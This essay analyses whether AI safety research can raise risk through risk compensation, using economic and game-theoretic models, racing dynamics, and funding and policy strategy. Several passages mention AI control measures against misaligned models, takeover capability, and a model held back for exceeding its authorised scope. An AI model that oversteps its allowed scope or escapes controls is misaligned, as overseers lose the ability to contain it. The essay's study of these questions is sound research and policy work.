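Even research that a company would never have done can lead to more harm if the company responds by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. If a safety technique halves the harm from each deployment of an AI system, total harm stays the same if deployments double and rises by half if they triple.

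More use also brings more benefits, so an increase in total harm doesn't prove the research was a mistake. People accept more car accidents than they would have in 1900 because cars are useful. The trade is much worse if the harm is a catastrophe nobody recovers from.

Frontier safety frameworks create risk compensation by design, because they let a company release a more dangerous model once it has adequate safeguards. Customers can respond to better safeguards in a similar way. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models businesses that limit AI systems' authority because of the risk of cyberattack, and use more of the systems' abilities when controls improve.

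*Notes on risk compensation*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how strong the effect can be with only one company. Outsiders first do an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If the company avoids one, its payoff is C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the system. A catastrophe gives it nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore

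e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

which is highest at C = S − k, or at C = 0 if S is smaller than k. The table uses k = 1. The last two columns assume that the company has no use for a capability above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
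| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 3 | 86% |

If a company can always gain more by taking more risk, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company keeps deploying systems it would previously have considered too dangerous. If those gains have a limit, safety work eventually starts to help, as it did with aeroplanes. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be very few crashes. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from recklessness, so further safety improvements saved lives.

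The author chose the formula for its simplicity and doesn't claim that it describes AI. One reader objected that AI companies weren't holding back much for safety reasons, so safety research could do little to make them less cautious. The author guessed that this was true at the time but might well change. By autumn 2026 it had changed at least somewhat. OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authorised scope. If a technique corrected this, OpenAI would probably release the model.

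### What competition adds

Competition gives a company another reason to use safety improvements to build more capable systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web app* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which each company balances the safety of its system against its performance. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also gives companies an incentive to build higher-performing systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that competition can cancel the breakthrough's entire safety benefit.

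The effect of safety research depends on whether companies have reached a performance boundary, beyond which improvement is too expensive to be worth pursuing. Companies at the boundary can't easily take more risk, so safety research makes them safer. Companies that have stopped short of it out of caution may respond to a small safety advance by moving closer to it and taking more risk. Safety research can therefore do the most good when companies care least about safety. It could even increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

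Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much of the benefit of better safety research companies would offset by racing faster in an illustrative scenario. Three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, each uses half its computing to make models more capable, the race takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the companies don't react, the chance falls to 63%. But with more productive safety research, a month's delay prevents less harm, so the companies raise the share of computing they use for capabilities to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. With larger improvements in safety research, the faster race cancels up to 34% of the gain. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures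 Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a model in which faster safety research has the opposite effect on speed. There are two companies, and a disaster can happen only when the more capable one is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research advances. A leader that pauses must wait D/g for safety to catch up, where D is the distance ahead and g is the speed of safety progress. If D = 2, doubling g from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the wait from eight units of time to four. Companies then lose less by pausing, so mutual restraint is easier to sustain.

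In this model, companies can still race even when safety progresses almost as fast as they can develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh compare two outcomes, racing and restraint. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. These results differ from Gan's partly because companies in this model can watch each other and change speed at any time, whereas Gan's choose one level of effort for the whole race.

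Cheaper computing can also raise or lower risk, as Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show. In their model, the odds of avoiding disaster grow with the computing a company spends on safety, raised to the power α. Performance grows with the computing spent on it, raised to the power β, and the odds fall with performance raised to the power θ. For identical companies, cheaper computing makes everyone safer only if

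α > θ × β

If α = β = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, a company with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster raises that chance to about 83% by doubling its computing for both purposes. If θ is 1.5 instead, so that capable systems are much harder to make safe, the same doubling lowers the chance to about 77%.

Together, the models suggest that safety research reliably lowers risk when companies are already moving about as fast as they can, or when it mostly protects systems they were going to deploy anyway. It is most likely to raise risk when fear of disaster is the main thing holding companies back and the research makes much more powerful systems acceptable.

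Data from other fields are mixed. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race, but many other studies have found little or none. People may also take years to respond to a safety improvement, so a short study could miss the effect.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which people in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development at different levels of risk. As the title indicates, players took the unsafe option when they fell behind. If companies also respond more to their position than to the level of danger, safer technology might not make them much more reckless. But the players had far less at stake than a company does, and nobody appears to have measured risk compensation at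 a real AI developer. To measure it, researchers would need to know which releases a company had rejected as unsafe and whether a new safeguard changed the decision.

### Are small failures useful?

If visible failures lead to more safety effort, research that prevents those failures could also prevent that effort. In the September forum post, the author would prefer companies not to use control measures against misaligned models while AI systems are too weak to take over the world, because the measures might keep early warnings small or hidden. In the author's view, controls would become essential once systems could take over without them. If systems became more capable still, controls would eventually fail, and only a system's own alignment would help.

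Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious warning, which would lead to rules that cut the risk of a later catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 8%. Research that only halves the chance of a warning raises that risk to 9%. But if the same research also directly cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than a ninth, the overall risk falls below 8% and the research is worth doing. The argument against research that makes warnings less likely is therefore strongest when the work hides today's failures and teaches nobody how to prevent worse ones.

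The ethical objection is that the victims of a preventable failure never agreed to serve as a warning. Someone who withholds a working safeguard shares responsibility for the harm they suffer. The author doesn't suggest causing incidents and wants to sacrifice as little safety as possible, but writes that more warning signs "would be great". Politicians would also have good reason to distrust safety advocates' advice if they learned that those advocates had withheld protections.

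Waiting also has practical problems. The author acknowledges that nobody knows exactly when AI systems will become able to take over, and a company that waited until then to install its controls would be relying on ones it had never seriously tested. Small failures may also lead to fixes that prevent larger, more persuasive failures. And some safety work produces warnings, as OpenAI says its monitoring did in September.

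People also disagree about what a warning means. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) says the case for optimism after the Hugging Face incident has been undersold. He compares the test to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags. A government that accepted his reading would have much less reason to impose new rules. The warning-signs argument supports investigating and publicising failures, but it is not a good reason to let them happen.

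### What researchers and funders conclude

Some people conclude that careful researchers should still work inside AI companies, because they may notice superficial fixes that others would accept and are close to decisions about training and release. This assumes that they would do the job differently from whoever the company would hire instead, or that managers would listen to them. Even helping the more careful company doesn't always reduce the risk of disaster. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often raises that risk, while a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely.

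Others propose funding research that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore companies' likely plans may duplicate their work, and suggest funding different research instead. This largely avoids paying for work that companies would have done anyway. But if companies neglect a topic because it is unprofitable, they may ignore the results for the same reason, so the strategy assumes that someone will eventually require or pay for the use of those results.

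A third group wants to make safety measures less burdensome for companies, as Anthropic did when it cut the computing needed for its weapons classifiers. Companies can adopt such measures without waiting for a law. The strategy assumes that the burden is the main obstacle to adoption and that companies won't use all the added safety to take more risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as an important, but possibly not the most important, predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible.

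The case for moving from technical research to policy depends on companies adopting safeguards unevenly. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that without regulation only cautious companies will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down and let reckless companies take the lead and attract the investment. The author admits that the weakest premise may be that caution slows companies down. OpenAI's costly new monitoring supports that premise, but Anthropic's later classifiers show that a safeguard can need very little extra computing. Cautious companies might also win customers who worry about leaked data.

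In Gan's model, a rule that delayed all three companies by up to 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, a much bigger change than more productive safety research would make. The model doesn't include how hard it would be to pass and enforce such a rule. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high enough risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, so a rule would also need a way to check that everyone had complied.

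The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for technical alignment research, made policy and public communication its priorities because it doubted that the research would succeed in time. The September forum post recommends funding the institute, along with work on how to verify treaties. Its author concedes that technology companies can also offset advocacy by lobbying more, but expects this to cost them far more than it costs the advocates. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* recommends having plans ready in case an AI disaster shifts opinion.

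A funder who expects companies to do most useful safety work eventually, and governments to act on a clear warning, has good reason to choose policy work. Someone who doubts that governments will act in time would do better to make safeguards so quick and inexpensive that even a company in a hurry will use them. The two strategies also complement each other. Legislators can more easily require such safeguards, and a rule that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of adopting them.
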